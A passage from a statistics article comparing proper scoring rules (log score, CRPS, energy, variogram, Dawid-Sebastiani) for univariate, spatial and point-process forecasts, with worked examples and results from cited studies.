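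### Different rankings of imperfect forecasts

All strictly proper scores agree that the true distribution is best. They can disagree about everything else, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that more data will not settle the matter. Du gives a simple case. Let outcomes follow N(0, 1), and let one forecaster state a standard deviation that is too large by some factor while another states one that is too small by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the expected losses compared with the true density are as follows:

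| Stated standard deviation | Expected loss in log score | Expected loss in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.092 |
| 1/2 | 0.81 | 0.046 |

The wide forecast is better under the log score and the narrow one is better under the CRPS. The two are equal under a third proper score, the spherical score, which divides p(y) by the square root of ∫ p(x)² dx.

Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, found a related pattern for yes-or-no events. If the true probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 are equally far off, so they have the same expected Brier score. The log score favours 0.5 (an expected score of −0.693, against −0.765 for 0.9), and the spherical score favours 0.9. In general, if two such forecasts err by the same amount in opposite directions, the log score favours the more uncertain one.

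Machete concludes that choosing a score means choosing which errors to tolerate. He recommends the spherical score when, for example, a central bank worries that overstating the chance of extreme inflation will cause panic buying. For seasonal droughts in Britain, understating the chance of a rare event may be the greater danger.

### The penalty in the tails

Under a normal forecast, the logarithmic score is z²/2 nats lower for an outcome z standard deviations from the mean than for an outcome at the mean, so doubling the distance quadruples the penalty. At six standard deviations the penalty is 18 nats, a factor of about 66 million in density. The CRPS falls only about in proportion to the distance, and at six standard deviations it is 5.2σ below its value at the mean.

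The penalty grows with the square of the distance because of the normal density, not the log score itself. Under a Laplace density, whose tails fall off exponentially, the penalty for the same outcome is 8.5 nats and grows linearly with distance.

One extreme outcome can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 on ordinary days and a rival always states 2. The correct forecaster gains an average of 0.32 nats a day over the rival. If an outcome of 6 then occurs, the rival gains 12.8 nats, which cancels about 40 days of the correct forecaster's lead. A forecast that gives zero density to an outcome that occurs has a total score of minus infinity, whatever it scored before.

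*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones, because it makes forecasters think carefully before they state either. Suppose an event has probability one in a thousand and a forecaster states one in a million. If the event happens, this forecaster scores 6.9 nats less than one who stated the true probability. Their Brier scores, −(1 − p)², differ by only 0.002. For an insurer or a dam engineer, the difference between those two probabilities may matter more than anything else in the forecast.

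Assigning an event zero probability also means claiming that it cannot happen, and one occurrence refutes that claim. Machete notes that Laplace's rule of succession discourages such claims as well. After 98 trials without an event, the rule gives it a probability of 1/100 on the next trial.

Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the log score is unbounded and too sensitive to small changes in the forecast, as *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) reports. Lowering a probability from 0.0001 to zero hardly alters a forecast, but if the event occurs, it changes the score from −9.2 to minus infinity. The forecaster may have reached zero by rounding, or because a simulation happened to produce no such case.

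Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show how an outlier can decide a comparison. Two models each predict two quantities, which turn out to be 0 and 0.5:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the first quantity | N(0, 0.01²) | N(0, 0.1²) |
| Log score at 0 | 3.69 | 1.38 |
| Forecast of the second quantity | N(5, 0.8²) | N(4.9, 0.85²) |
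| Log score at 0.5 | −16.5 | −14.15 |
| Average | −6.42 | −6.38 |

The first model was far better on the first quantity, and both were badly wrong on the second. The second model wins because its forecast of the second quantity was very slightly less wrong. It also wins under the CRPS. Bolin and Wallin call a score robust only if it stays bounded however extreme the outcome, which neither the log score nor the CRPS does.

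Evaluators have tried to soften the logarithmic score's severe penalty for outcomes that the forecast treated as very unlikely. In 2000, Weigend and Shi considered trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme scores. But trimming removes the events that the penalty is meant to catch. Setting a floor under the score instead makes it improper, as happened in the FluSight contests.

### Sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest

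Gneiting and Raftery compared the scores on 16,015 records of real two-day-ahead forecasts of sea-level pressure from the first half of 2000. The forecasts came from a University of Washington ensemble, which consisted of five runs of a weather model from different starting states. The average of the five runs had a root-mean-square error of 3.30 millibars, but the ensemble's typical standard deviation was only 2.13, too small by a factor of about 1.55.

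To correct this, they used a normal forecast centred on the ensemble mean and multiplied the ensemble's standard deviation by an inflation factor r, the same for every record. They then found the r that gave the best average under each score:

| Score | Best inflation factor r |
|---|---|
| Log score | 2.41 |
| Quadratic score, the Brier score's counterpart for densities | 2.18 |
| Spherical score | 1.84 |
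| CRPS | 1.62 |
| Linear score (improper) | 0.05 |
| Probability score (improper) | 0.02 |

The log score's figure follows from the formula for the normal density. The average score is highest when r² equals the average squared ratio of each error to its own ensemble's standard deviation. That average must have been about 5.8. In some records the five results almost coincided, so even an ordinary error was many times the spread. For example, an error of 3 millibars with a spread of 0.3 gives a squared ratio of 100. If 1% of the records were like this, they would account for 1.0 of the 5.8.

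The CRPS measures errors in millibars, so these records have much less influence. In the same example, raising r from 1.62 to 2.41 improves the log score by 10 nats but the CRPS by only 0.13 millibars. The factor that gives the best CRPS is therefore close to the overall ratio of 1.55.

The linear score, which is improper, favours very narrow densities placed where outcomes are most concentrated, here at the ensemble mean. With a factor of 0.05, the forecasts typically have a standard deviation of about 0.1 millibars, though their errors were around 3.3 millibars.

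No single factor was correct, so no proper score could identify one. Intervals meant to contain half of the outcomes did so at r = 1.78, and those meant to contain 90% did so at r = 2.11. Both intervals are too wide at the factor with the best log score and too narrow at the one with the best CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the CRPS because it is less sensitive to extreme cases. But the log score also exposed a fault in the model, which gave near-certain forecasts when its five runs agreed closely. Adding a constant to the forecast variance would address that fault more directly than changing the score.

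### Places that are hard to predict

The log score and the CRPS also weight locations differently when some are harder to predict than others. Bolin and Wallin call a score locally scale invariant if the penalty for a small error in the forecast's mean or standard deviation, measured relative to the true standard deviation, does not depend on that standard deviation. They prove that the log score has this property. The CRPS lacks it because its penalty for the same relative error grows in proportion to the standard deviation.

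Take two stations where the true standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. One model doubles the standard deviation at the predictable station and is right at the other. A second model is right at the predictable station and overstates the standard deviation by 30% at the other. The expected losses, added over the two stations, are:

| | Loss in log score | Loss in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 100% too wide at the predictable station | 0.318 | 0.0092 |
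| 30% too wide at the variable station | 0.058 | 0.0110 |

The log score ranks the second model well ahead of the first, but the CRPS favours the first, even though the first model's relative error is more than three times as large.

When a map is made from irregularly spaced measurements, leave-one-out cross-validation predicts stations with close neighbours more accurately than isolated ones, so the isolated stations dominate the average CRPS. Bolin and Wallin simulated 100 measurements of a random field 2,000 times and compared the true model with models that had the wrong range of spatial correlation. The log score picked the true model more often than the CRPS did. When they added a large error to one measurement, wrong choices became more common, but versions of the CRPS that cap the distance penalty were less affected.

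They also propose a scaled CRPS, which divides the distance between forecast and outcome by the forecast's expected spread. It is locally scale invariant, still gives credit for near misses, and performed much like the log score when there were no outliers.

Evaluators do not always want to weight all predictions equally. If a model predicts disease cases by county, larger counties have larger counts and larger errors. A locally scale invariant score removes the weighting by population, so each person in a small county gets more weight than each person in a large one.

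## What does the score measure when one forecast covers many locations?

A rainfall forecast for a river basin can give a joint probability distribution for the readings at all the gauges. Its log score is the logarithm of the joint density at the observed readings. The score therefore depends on how the readings vary together under the forecast, as well as on the forecast for each gauge. Two forecasts can give the same distribution at each gauge but very different probabilities of heavy rain at all of them on the same day.

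### The multivariate normal log score

The standard model for a spatial forecast is a Gaussian process, which gives the values at any finite set of locations a multivariate normal distribution. The forecaster supplies a mean for each location and a covariance function for each pair. A common choice is the exponential covariance,

Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = σ² exp(−dᵢⱼ/φ),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the locations. The variance at each location is σ², and the range φ sets how quickly the correlation fades. Locations a distance φ apart have a correlation of 0.37, and at three times that distance it is 0.05. Walsh, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model Framework to Quantify Uncertainty of Tropical Cyclone Precipitation*, use this covariance for the errors of rainfall forecasts.

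For n locations with mean vector m and covariance matrix Σ, the log score is

log p(y) = −0.919n − ½ log det Σ − ½ (y − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − m).

The determinant term corresponds to −log σ in the score for a single quantity. By the chain rule, det Σ is the product of the variances of the one-step forecasts. Strong correlation makes most of these variances small, so the forecast concentrates its probability on a small set of possible maps and scores highly if the actual map is one of them.

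The quadratic term adds up the squared one-step errors, each divided by its one-step variance. If the forecast is right, the sum averages n. It grows when the observed pattern is unlikely under the forecast, even if each value is ordinary by itself.

The two neighbouring towns from the chain rule example illustrate both terms. Each town's forecast was N(20, 2²), with a correlation of 0.8 between the two towns. The determinant is det Σ = 4 × 4 × (1 − 0.8²) = 5.76, so the determinant term is −0.88. For temperatures of 23 and 22, the quadratic term is −1.18 and the joint score is −3.89, as before. If the second town had recorded 18, which is as far below its mean as 22 is above it, the quadratic term would have been −7.85 and the joint score −10.56.

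Evaluators also use the determinant and quadratic terms for forecasts that are not normal. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, call the resulting score the Dawid-Sebastiani score. It is proper, but it depends only on the forecast's means and covariances, so it cannot distinguish between two forecasts that share them.

### Joint and pointwise scoring

Many evaluations score the marginal density at each location and add up the results, without ever computing a joint density. In the example, this pointwise score is −2.74 − 2.11 = −4.85 whether the second town records 22 or 18, because both temperatures are equally far from that town's mean. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023) make the same comparison with a correlation of 0.9 in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*. Their two points have identical marginal densities,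 but one lies where the joint density is very low, so only the joint score differs between them.

Pointwise scoring, which adds the marginal log scores across locations, is proper because each term is a proper score for its own marginal density. But it is not strictly proper for the joint forecast, because every joint density with the right marginals gets the same score. As Ziel and Berk point out, this means no sum of marginal scores can identify the correlation. Pointwise scoring gives the same result as removing all dependence from the forecast and then scoring it jointly.

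A forecaster can get the dependence between locations right even under a pointwise score, which does not reward it. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained a global weather model called FGN only on the CRPS of single locations, yet its forecasts had realistic spatial structure. They attribute this to the model's design, in which one random vector of 32 numbers drives the variation over the whole globe. With so few random numbers shared by so many places, the model could hardly vary each place independently.

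The meaning of "marginal" also depends on what the forecaster already knows. If the forecast for a gauge uses today's readings from its neighbours, as in leave-one-out cross-validation, its density already reflects spatial dependence, and a wrong correlation can lower the score. Pointwise scoring ignores only the dependence that remains among the values being predicted. Cooper and colleagues note that the joint and pointwise measures are often close, or even identical, when the observations are independent given the model's parameters. With strong dependence the two measures are different quantities, and in Cooper and colleagues' time-series experiments joint scoring was more reliable for choosing the better model.

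### Splitting the score with a copula

The difference between the joint and pointwise scores is itself the logarithm of a density. Sklar's theorem states that any joint distribution with continuous marginals separates into those marginals and a copula, which describes the dependence. To obtain the copula, replace each value yᵢ by uᵢ = Fᵢ(yᵢ), the probability that the forecast gave to a value no higher than yᵢ. Under the forecast, each uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the copula density c is the joint density of these numbers. The log score then splits into

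log p(y) = Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ) + log c(u₁, …, uₙ).

For the two towns, the log copula density is +0.96 when the temperatures are 23 and 22, and −5.71 when they are 23 and 18. It is always zero under independence.

A change of units, or any other increasing transformation of the values, leaves the copula term unchanged. Under the log score, the marginal and copula terms are both in nats, and their sum is the score of the whole forecast. The two parts are harder to combine under other scores. Ziel and Berk measure the marginals with the CRPS, which has the units of the outcome, and the copula with a score that has no units. They multiply the two because a sum would depend on the scale.

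The expected loss also splits into a marginal part and a copula part. The marginal part is always the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences at the separate locations. If the stated marginals are correct, the copula part is the divergence between the true and stated copulas, which is zero only when the two are the same. If the marginals are wrong, the uᵢ are not uniform, and a wrong copula can score better than the true one.

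Suppose the values at two sites are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and a forecaster states a standard deviation of 0.5 at both. The copula term averages 0.83 nats if the forecaster states the true correlation and 1.44 nats if the forecaster states 0.74. Because the stated standard deviations are too small, the values at the two sites usually differ by more than the forecast allows for, and stating a lower correlation partly compensates for this.

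Fissler and Hoga (2024) prove in *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* that in general no strictly proper score exists for copula forecasts alone. To see why, suppose two values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They stay independent if 10 is added to both. A strictly proper score for copulas would therefore give the forecast "independent" the best expected score in both situations. Now let a fair coin toss decide which situation applies. The expected score is the average of the two, so "independent" would still score best. But the values are now strongly dependent, because either both exceed 10 or neither does.

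The obstacle disappears if all the competing forecasts share the same, correct marginals. For other cases, Fissler and Hoga propose a two-step test that compares the marginal scores first, and the copula scores only if the marginals are equally accurate. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee that the true copula will score best when the marginals are wrong, and suggest checking separately that the uᵢ look uniform.

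### Two sites, then a hundred

Between two multivariate normal densities with the same mean, the expected loss has a closed form. Let Σ₀ be the true covariance matrix and Σ₁ the stated one. The quadratic term of the forecast averages −½ tr(Σ₁⁻¹Σ₀), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the true density it averages −n/2. Subtracting one expected score from the other gives

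loss = ½ [tr(Σ₁⁻¹Σ₀) − n + log(det Σ₁ / det Σ₀)],

the form stated in *How Good are Low-Rank Approximations in Gaussian Process Regression?* (2020).

If the values at two sites are each standard normal, the true correlation is 0.9 and the forecast correlation is 0, then Σ₁ is the identity matrix. The trace is 2, which equals the number of sites, so only the determinants contribute to the loss. Since det Σ₁ = 1 and det Σ₀ = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, the loss is ½ log(1/0.19) = 0.83 nats.

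If the true correlation is 0 and the forecast uses 0.9, the trace is 2/0.19 = 10.53. The loss is ½ (10.53 − 2 + log 0.19) = 3.43 nats, about four times as much.

The reason for the asymmetry becomes clear if we replace the two values by their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. These are independent of each other under both densities. With a correlation of 0.9 their variances are 1.9 and 0.1, and with no correlation both are 1. The loss is then the sum of two single-quantity losses, which follow the earlier formula for a wrong standard deviation:

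| | Loss from the sum | Loss from the difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth 0.9, forecast 0 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Truth 0, forecast 0.9 | 0.08 | 3.35 | 3.43 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from the difference between the sites. A forecaster who ignores a real correlation overstates the standard deviation of this difference by a factor of 3.2, while one who assumes a correlation that does not exist understates it by the same factor. The log score penalizes the second error, which is overconfidence, much more severely. In both cases the pointwise loss is zero, because every marginal is correct.

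Suppose 100 such sites lie in a line with an exponential covariance, so that sites k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9ᵏ. With this covariance on a line, once the value at the previous site is known, earlier sites add no information about the next one. Each of the 99 sites after the first therefore has a variance of 0.19 given the previous site, and det Σ₀ = 0.19⁹⁹. The true density has an expected score of −59.7 and a forecast of independence has −141.9, an expected loss of 99 × 0.83 = 82 nats, or a factor of about 5 × 10³⁵ in density. If instead the sites are independent and the forecast has the 0.9ᵏ correlations, the expected loss is 99 × 3.43 = 340 nats.

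### Dense sites in a fixed region

These losses depend on how close together the sites are. Suppose the sites lie on a line a distance δ apart, with an exponential covariance. The one-step variance is σ²(1 − exp(−2δ/φ)), which for small δ is approximately

2δσ²/φ.

For a short step, the variance σ² and the range φ matter only through their ratio, σ²/φ. If the sites are dense, almost every term of the chain rule comes from a short step, so the joint score mostly tests this ratio. A forecast with twice the true ratio gives each short step twice its true variance and loses ½ (log 2 + ½ − 1) = 0.097 nats per site.

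For a numerical comparison, let the true field on a line of length 1 have variance 1 and range 0.2, a ratio of 5. A "broad" forecast doubles both, to variance 2 and range 0.4, which leaves the ratio at 5. A "rough" forecast keeps the variance at 1 and halves the range to 0.1, which doubles the ratio to 10. The expected losses in nats are:

| Sites on the line | Broad forecast, joint | Broad forecast, pointwise | Rough forecast, joint | Rough forecast, pointwise |
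|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.40 | 1.06 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.41 | 9.75 | 9.06 | 0 |
| 1,001 | 0.41 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 0 |

Pointwise and joint scoring rank the two forecasts in opposite order. Every marginal of the broad forecast is wrong, and pointwise scoring counts that error again at each site. Joint scoring hardly penalizes it, because neighbouring sites have almost the same value, so extra sites add little evidence about how far the field as a whole varies. The rough forecast has perfect marginals, so it loses nothing under pointwise scoring, but it loses 96 nats under joint scoring.

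Zhang (2004), in *Inconsistent Estimation and Asymptotically Equal Interpolations in Model-Based Geostatistics*, proved the general result behind this pattern for the Matérn family of covariances, which adds a smoothness parameter ν to the variance σ² and range φ. The exponential covariance is the member with ν = ½. Two Gaussian processes with the same mean and the same ν, observed in a bounded region in one, two or three dimensions, are "equivalent" if and only if they have the same σ²/φ^(2ν). For the exponential covariance, this is the ratio of variance to range.

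Equivalent processes assign probability zero to the same events, so no amount of data from the region can identify the true process with certainty. The expected difference in log score also stays bounded however many sites are added. If the ratios differ, the expected difference grows without limit. Zhang also showed that if the modeller fixes the range at any value, even a wrong one, and chooses the variance that maximizes the likelihood, the estimated ratio converges to the true one.

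Ying (1991) had already shown, in *Asymptotic properties of a maximum likelihood estimator*, that the ratio can be estimated consistently for the exponential covariance on a line. *The Role of the Range Parameter for Estimation and Prediction in Geostatistics* (2011) calls such a quantity "microergodic", a term from Michael Stein. The limitation depends on the dimension. According to *Asymptotic analysis of maximum likelihood estimation of covariance parameters for Gaussian processes* (2020), dense data can determine variance and range separately in five or more dimensions. The limitation also applies only to a fixed region. If the line becomes longer instead of more densely sampled, the broad forecast loses a further 0.31 nats for each unit of length, so its error eventually becomes detectable.

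Zhang tested the theory on 1,000 simulated fields for each setting, on a unit square with an exponential covariance. With a true variance of 1 and a range of 0.2, the estimates varied as follows:

| Standard deviation of the estimate | 125 sites | 289 sites | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.066 | 0.058 | −12% |
| Variance | 0.281 | 0.269 | −4% |
| Variance divided by range | 0.785 | 0.455 | −42% |

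More than doubling the number of sites made the estimate of the ratio much more certain but barely improved the estimates of variance and range. The log-likelihood, the joint log score of the data under each pair of parameters, hardly changed at larger ranges when the ratio was held constant. Walsh and colleagues had the same problem with simulated storms. Their estimates of variance and range had a correlation of 0.996, so they modelled the logarithm of the ratio instead.

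All of this assumes that the smoothness ν is known. Dense data also carry information about ν, but *On Information About Covariance Parameters in Gaussian Matérn Random Fields* (2022) shows that the amount depends heavily on the arrangement of the sites and on the true model.

### Do users want fine-scale behaviour to dominate?

Getting the size of the differences between neighbouring sites wrong worsens almost every term of the joint score, while getting the variation of the whole region wrong worsens only a few. Whether this weighting is desirable depends on what the forecast is for.

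It suits someone who wants to fill in a map between measurements. Midway between two sites a small distance h apart, the variance of the predicted value is about hσ²/(2φ), which again depends only on the ratio σ²/φ. With sites 0.01 apart, the true process and the broad forecast both give a variance of about 0.025, while the rough forecast gives 0.05. Stein (1988), in *Asymptotically Efficient Prediction of a Random Field with a Misspecified Covariance Function*, had shown for general Gaussian processes that a wrong covariance predicts as well as the true one in the limit, as long as the two are equivalent.

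Zhang found the same in simulations. He simulated a field with variance 1 and range 0.2, then used its values at 289 sites to predict it at 31 other points, with the true covariance and two wrong ones. The covariance with variance 2 and range 0.4, which has the same ratio of variance to range as the truth, gave almost the same predictions and prediction variances as the true one. The covariance with variance 1.8 and range 0.4, whose ratio is 4.5 instead of 5, gave similar predictions but noticeably different prediction variances, even though it looks closer to the truth than the other when plotted against distance. Zhang adds that cross-validation cannot effectively detect a wrong covariance that is equivalent to the right one, because the two predict each left-out point almost identically.

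In this field, effects often appear mainly in the stated uncertainty. Fuglstad, Simpson and colleagues (2015), in *Does non-stationary spatial data always require non-stationary random fields?*, modelled annual rainfall in the United States with a covariance that varies from place to place. Their experience and earlier work suggested that such models change the prediction variances much more than the predicted values. A user who looks only at the predicted map may therefore see little benefit from a large gain in joint log score.

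Someone who needs the average over the region has different priorities. In the example on the line, the average of the field has a standard deviation of 0.57. The broad forecast gives 1.01 and the rough forecast 0.42. Suppose a reservoir overflows if the average exceeds 1:

| | Probability that the average exceeds 1 | Expected loss in log score for the average alone |
|---|---|---|
| True process | 3.9% | 0 |
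| Broad forecast | 16% | 0.23 |
| Rough forecast | 0.9% | 0.10 |

Both forecasts are wrong about the overflow by a factor of about four, in opposite directions. But with 1,001 sites, the broad forecast is 95.5 nats ahead on the joint score. Scoring only the average is also proper, and it puts the rough forecast slightly ahead.

Alet and colleagues regard the marginal distributions as the most relevant for users who care about the weather at one place and time. Pointwise scoring serves these users well. An evaluator can report the joint score together with scores for single sites and regional averages, since none of these makes the others redundant. Each user can then see whether a forecast is good at the scale that matters to them. The joint score alone does not show this because it combines errors at all scales.

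The emphasis on fine detail also makes the joint score sensitive to how the data were collected. Suppose the 1,001 readings include independent instrument errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of the field's. A forecast that describes the field perfectly but omits these errors loses only 0.03 nats in total under pointwise scoring, because the errors raise the variance at each site by only 1%. Under joint scoring it loses about 520 nats, because the variance of the step between neighbouring sites is only 0.01 in the field itself and the two sites' errors add about 0.02.

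The remedy is to add the measurement error to the model as a component called a nugget. *On identifiability and consistency of the nugget in Gaussian spatial process models* (2019) extends Zhang's result to this case. In up to three dimensions, dense data can determine the error variance and the ratio, but still not the field's variance and range separately. Noise also slows estimation of the field's parameters. For the exponential covariance on a line, *Infill asymptotics for a stochastic process model with measurement error* (2000) shows that the estimation error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of sites, so halving it takes sixteen times as many sites instead of the usual four. With noisy data, fine-scale behaviour still dominates the joint score, but much of that behaviour is noise.

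### Forecasts of where events occur

Some spatial forecasts predict where events such as earthquakes, wildfires or crimes will occur, instead of values at fixed sites. Both the number of events and their positions are uncertain. In *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts*, Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2021) show that the log score extends to such point patterns and remains strictly proper. The score uses the forecast's joint density for the observed number of events at their observed positions.

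The simplest model is a Poisson process, in which events occur independently of each other with an intensity λ(s), the expected number per unit area at position s. If events occur at s₁, …, sₙ, the log score is

Σᵢ log λ(sᵢ) − ∫ λ(s) ds.

The sum rewards high intensity where events occurred. The integral is the expected total number of events, and subtracting it penalizes a forecaster for raising the intensity everywhere.

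Suppose two forecasts both have an expected count of five earthquakes in a region of 100 square kilometres. One spreads the five evenly, and the other puts four in the eastern half and one in the western half. If three earthquakes occur, all in the east, the even forecast scores 3 log 0.05 − 5 = −13.99 and the uneven one scores 3 log 0.08 − 5 = −12.58. If none occur, both score −5, and a forecast with an expected count of two would score −2.

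A region without events is therefore evidence too. For this reason, Montcho, Rue and colleagues (2026), in *Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process*, leave out whole regions, including the empty parts, and compute the joint log score there. Their model is a Poisson process whose log intensity is a Gaussian process, so events can cluster where the unknown intensity is high.

In many models where events attract or repel each other, the joint density's normalizing constant is very hard to compute. Brehmer and colleagues consider the Hyvärinen score as a substitute for the log score, but it ignores the probabilities that the forecast gives to different numbers of events. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends the log score whenever the densities are known, in particular when all the competing models are Poisson. Another option, common for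 earthquake forecasts, is to divide the region into cells and score the number of events in each.

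## How well does the score detect wrong spatial dependence in practice?

A forecast with the wrong spatial dependence has a lower expected joint log score than the true distribution, but with few observations, random variation can hide the difference. Statisticians fix the probability of a false alarm, usually at 5%, before calculating a test's power, which is the probability that it detects an error of a given size.

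Many forecasters supply only a set of simulated maps (an ensemble), with no formula for the density. Much of the research is therefore about whether scores that need only an ensemble can replace the log score.

### The energy, variogram and Dawid-Sebastiani scores

In the formulas below, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, y is the observed map, and higher scores are better.

The energy score extends the CRPS to several quantities by replacing the absolute difference between two values with the Euclidean distance between two maps:

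ES = ½ E‖X − X′‖ − E‖X − y‖.

It is strictly proper. The variogram score compares the observed difference between each pair of sites with the difference that the forecast implies:

VS = −Σᵢ Σⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²,

where p is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. It is proper but not strictly proper. Adding 10 degrees to the forecast at every site, for example, leaves it unchanged.

For a forecast with mean vector m and covariance matrix Σ, the Dawid-Sebastiani score is

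DSS = −log det Σ − (y − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − m).

For a normal forecast it is twice the log score plus a constant, so the two always rank normal forecasts in the same order.

The example of the two neighbouring towns, each with the forecast N(20, 2²), shows how the variogram score responds to dependence. With p = 0.5 and observed temperatures of 23 and 22, the score is −0.01 if the forecast correlation is 0.8 and −0.29 if it is zero. With observed temperatures of 23 and 18, the scores are −3.44 and −1.46, so the forecast of independence scores better.

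### The most powerful test between two densities

The log score has a special advantage when the choice is between two fully specified densities. Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a map came from the density p₀ or from p₁. The evaluator must decide in advance which maps will count as evidence against p₀. Adding a map y to this set raises the probability of a false alarm in proportion to p₀(y), and raises the power in proportion to p₁(y). To get the most power for a given false-alarm rate, the evaluator should start with the maps that have the highest ratio p₁(y)/p₀(y) and stop when the false-alarm rate reaches its limit. The best test therefore rejects p₀ when

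log p₁(y) − log p₀(y) > log k,

where the limit on false alarms determines k. The left side is the difference in joint log score. With several independent maps, it is the sum of the differences.

This result is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. We can prove it by comparing the set A of maps that satisfy the inequality with any other set B whose false-alarm rate is no higher. Maps in A but not in B have p₁ > k p₀, and maps in B but not in A have p₁ ≤ k p₀. The power of A minus the power of B is therefore at least k times the false-alarm rate of A minus that of B, and this difference in rates is not negative.

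The lemma assumes that one of the two densities is true, but usually both forecasts are wrong and the evaluator wants to know which is better. The lemma also assumes that neither density has unknown parameters. The best set of maps for detecting a correlation of 0.1 is not the best set for detecting 0.9, so no single test is the most powerful against every correlation. The lemma's guarantee covers only the exact densities, not densities estimated from an ensemble.

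### Power against nineteen kinds of error

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, compared the scores on 19 kinds of forecast error. They simulated 30 observations from a known distribution with between 16 and 4,096 variables, and tested whether the true distribution scored better than a wrong forecast. They set the size of each error so that the log score would detect it 80% of the time. The log score is therefore the benchmark for the other scores, and its power of 0.80 was fixed by design.

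Six of the errors concern correlations between normal variables whose marginal distributions are all correct. The sizes that they chose show how sensitive the log score is:

| Number of variables | Correlation between all pairs, forecast as zero | No correlation, forecast between all pairs | Correlation within separate pairs, forecast as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.206 | 0.127 | 0.306 |
| 64 | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.159 |
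| 256 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.080 |
| 1,024 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| 4,096 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.020 |

Even a correlation of 0.005 between every pair of the 1,024 variables makes the standard deviation of their total 2.4 times what a forecast of independence implies. Anyone who needs a regional total would want to detect that error. Correlations of 0.040 only within separate pairs raise the standard deviation of the total by just 2%.

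The next table gives the power of the other scores. For each number of variables, Marcotte and colleagues took the ensemble size that gave the highest power, and then averaged over the numbers of variables:

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid-Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a correlation between all pairs | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Invents a correlation between all pairs | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
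| Misses correlations of alternating sign | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Invents correlations of alternating sign | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Misses correlations within separate pairs | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Invents correlations within separate pairs | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Wrong mean for every variable | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The CRPS, averaged over the variables, depends only on the marginals, so it contains no information about any of the six correlation errors. Its power should therefore be 0.05, the false-alarm rate. Its figures are slightly higher, probably because picking the best ensemble size favors results that are high by chance.

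The number of simulated draws made a large difference. When the forecast missed a correlation between all pairs of variables, the energy score reached a power of 0.5 only with 16 variables and at least 8,192 draws. The variogram score reached a power of 0.2 with up to 128 variables, regardless of the number of draws. To match the log score, both scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of observations instead of 30.

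The Dawid-Sebastiani score reached a power of 0.8 only with 32 variables and 16,384 draws. These forecasts were normal, so with the exact covariance matrix it would have had the same power as the log score. The whole shortfall comes from estimating the matrix from the ensemble, which requires more draws than variables. The log score was computed from the exact density, so a forecaster who supplies only an ensemble can't count on the log score's advantage in these tables.

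The two scores above 0.80 in the last row of the table don't contradict the Neyman-Pearson lemma, because Marcotte and colleagues tested whether the average score difference was above zero, which is not the lemma's test. In their case of one normal variable whose forecast mean is wrong by 0.91 standard deviations, the true distribution leads by an average of 0.41 nats. Over 30 observations, that is 2.5 standard errors above zero, which gives a power of 0.80. The lemma's test instead compares the result with the average expected if the wrong forecast were true, which is −0.41 nats. The distance is then 5.0 standard errors, and the power exceeds 0.999.

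How often the other scores fail also depends on the size of the error. With 16 variables and 4,096 draws, Marcotte and colleagues raised the missing correlation step by step, and every score except the CRPS eventually detected it almost every time. For correlations up to 0.4, the Dawid-Sebastiani and variogram scores were clearly more reliable than the energy score.

They also tried more realistic distributions. They fitted a forecasting model to output from a network of solar power plants, treated the fitted model as the truth, and removed all correlations by shuffling the simulated values of each variable. An operator who used the shuffled forecast to choose which plants to run, and how much electricity to promise, would have earned 2.3% less. The same test on air pollution and electricity data gave these powers for 30 observations:

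| Data | Variables | Log score | CRPS | Energy | Variogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 9,864 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Air pollution | 12,960 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Electricity | 8,880 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The figures for the energy and variogram scores are probably too high, because Marcotte and colleagues used the same simulated values as both observations and forecasts.

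### Is the energy score blind to wrong correlations?

Many forecasters distrust the energy score because of a 2013 working paper by Pinson and Tastu. In that paper's worst case, a forecast that treats two perfectly correlated values as independent changes the energy score by only 7%, as Alexander, Coulon and colleagues note in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021).

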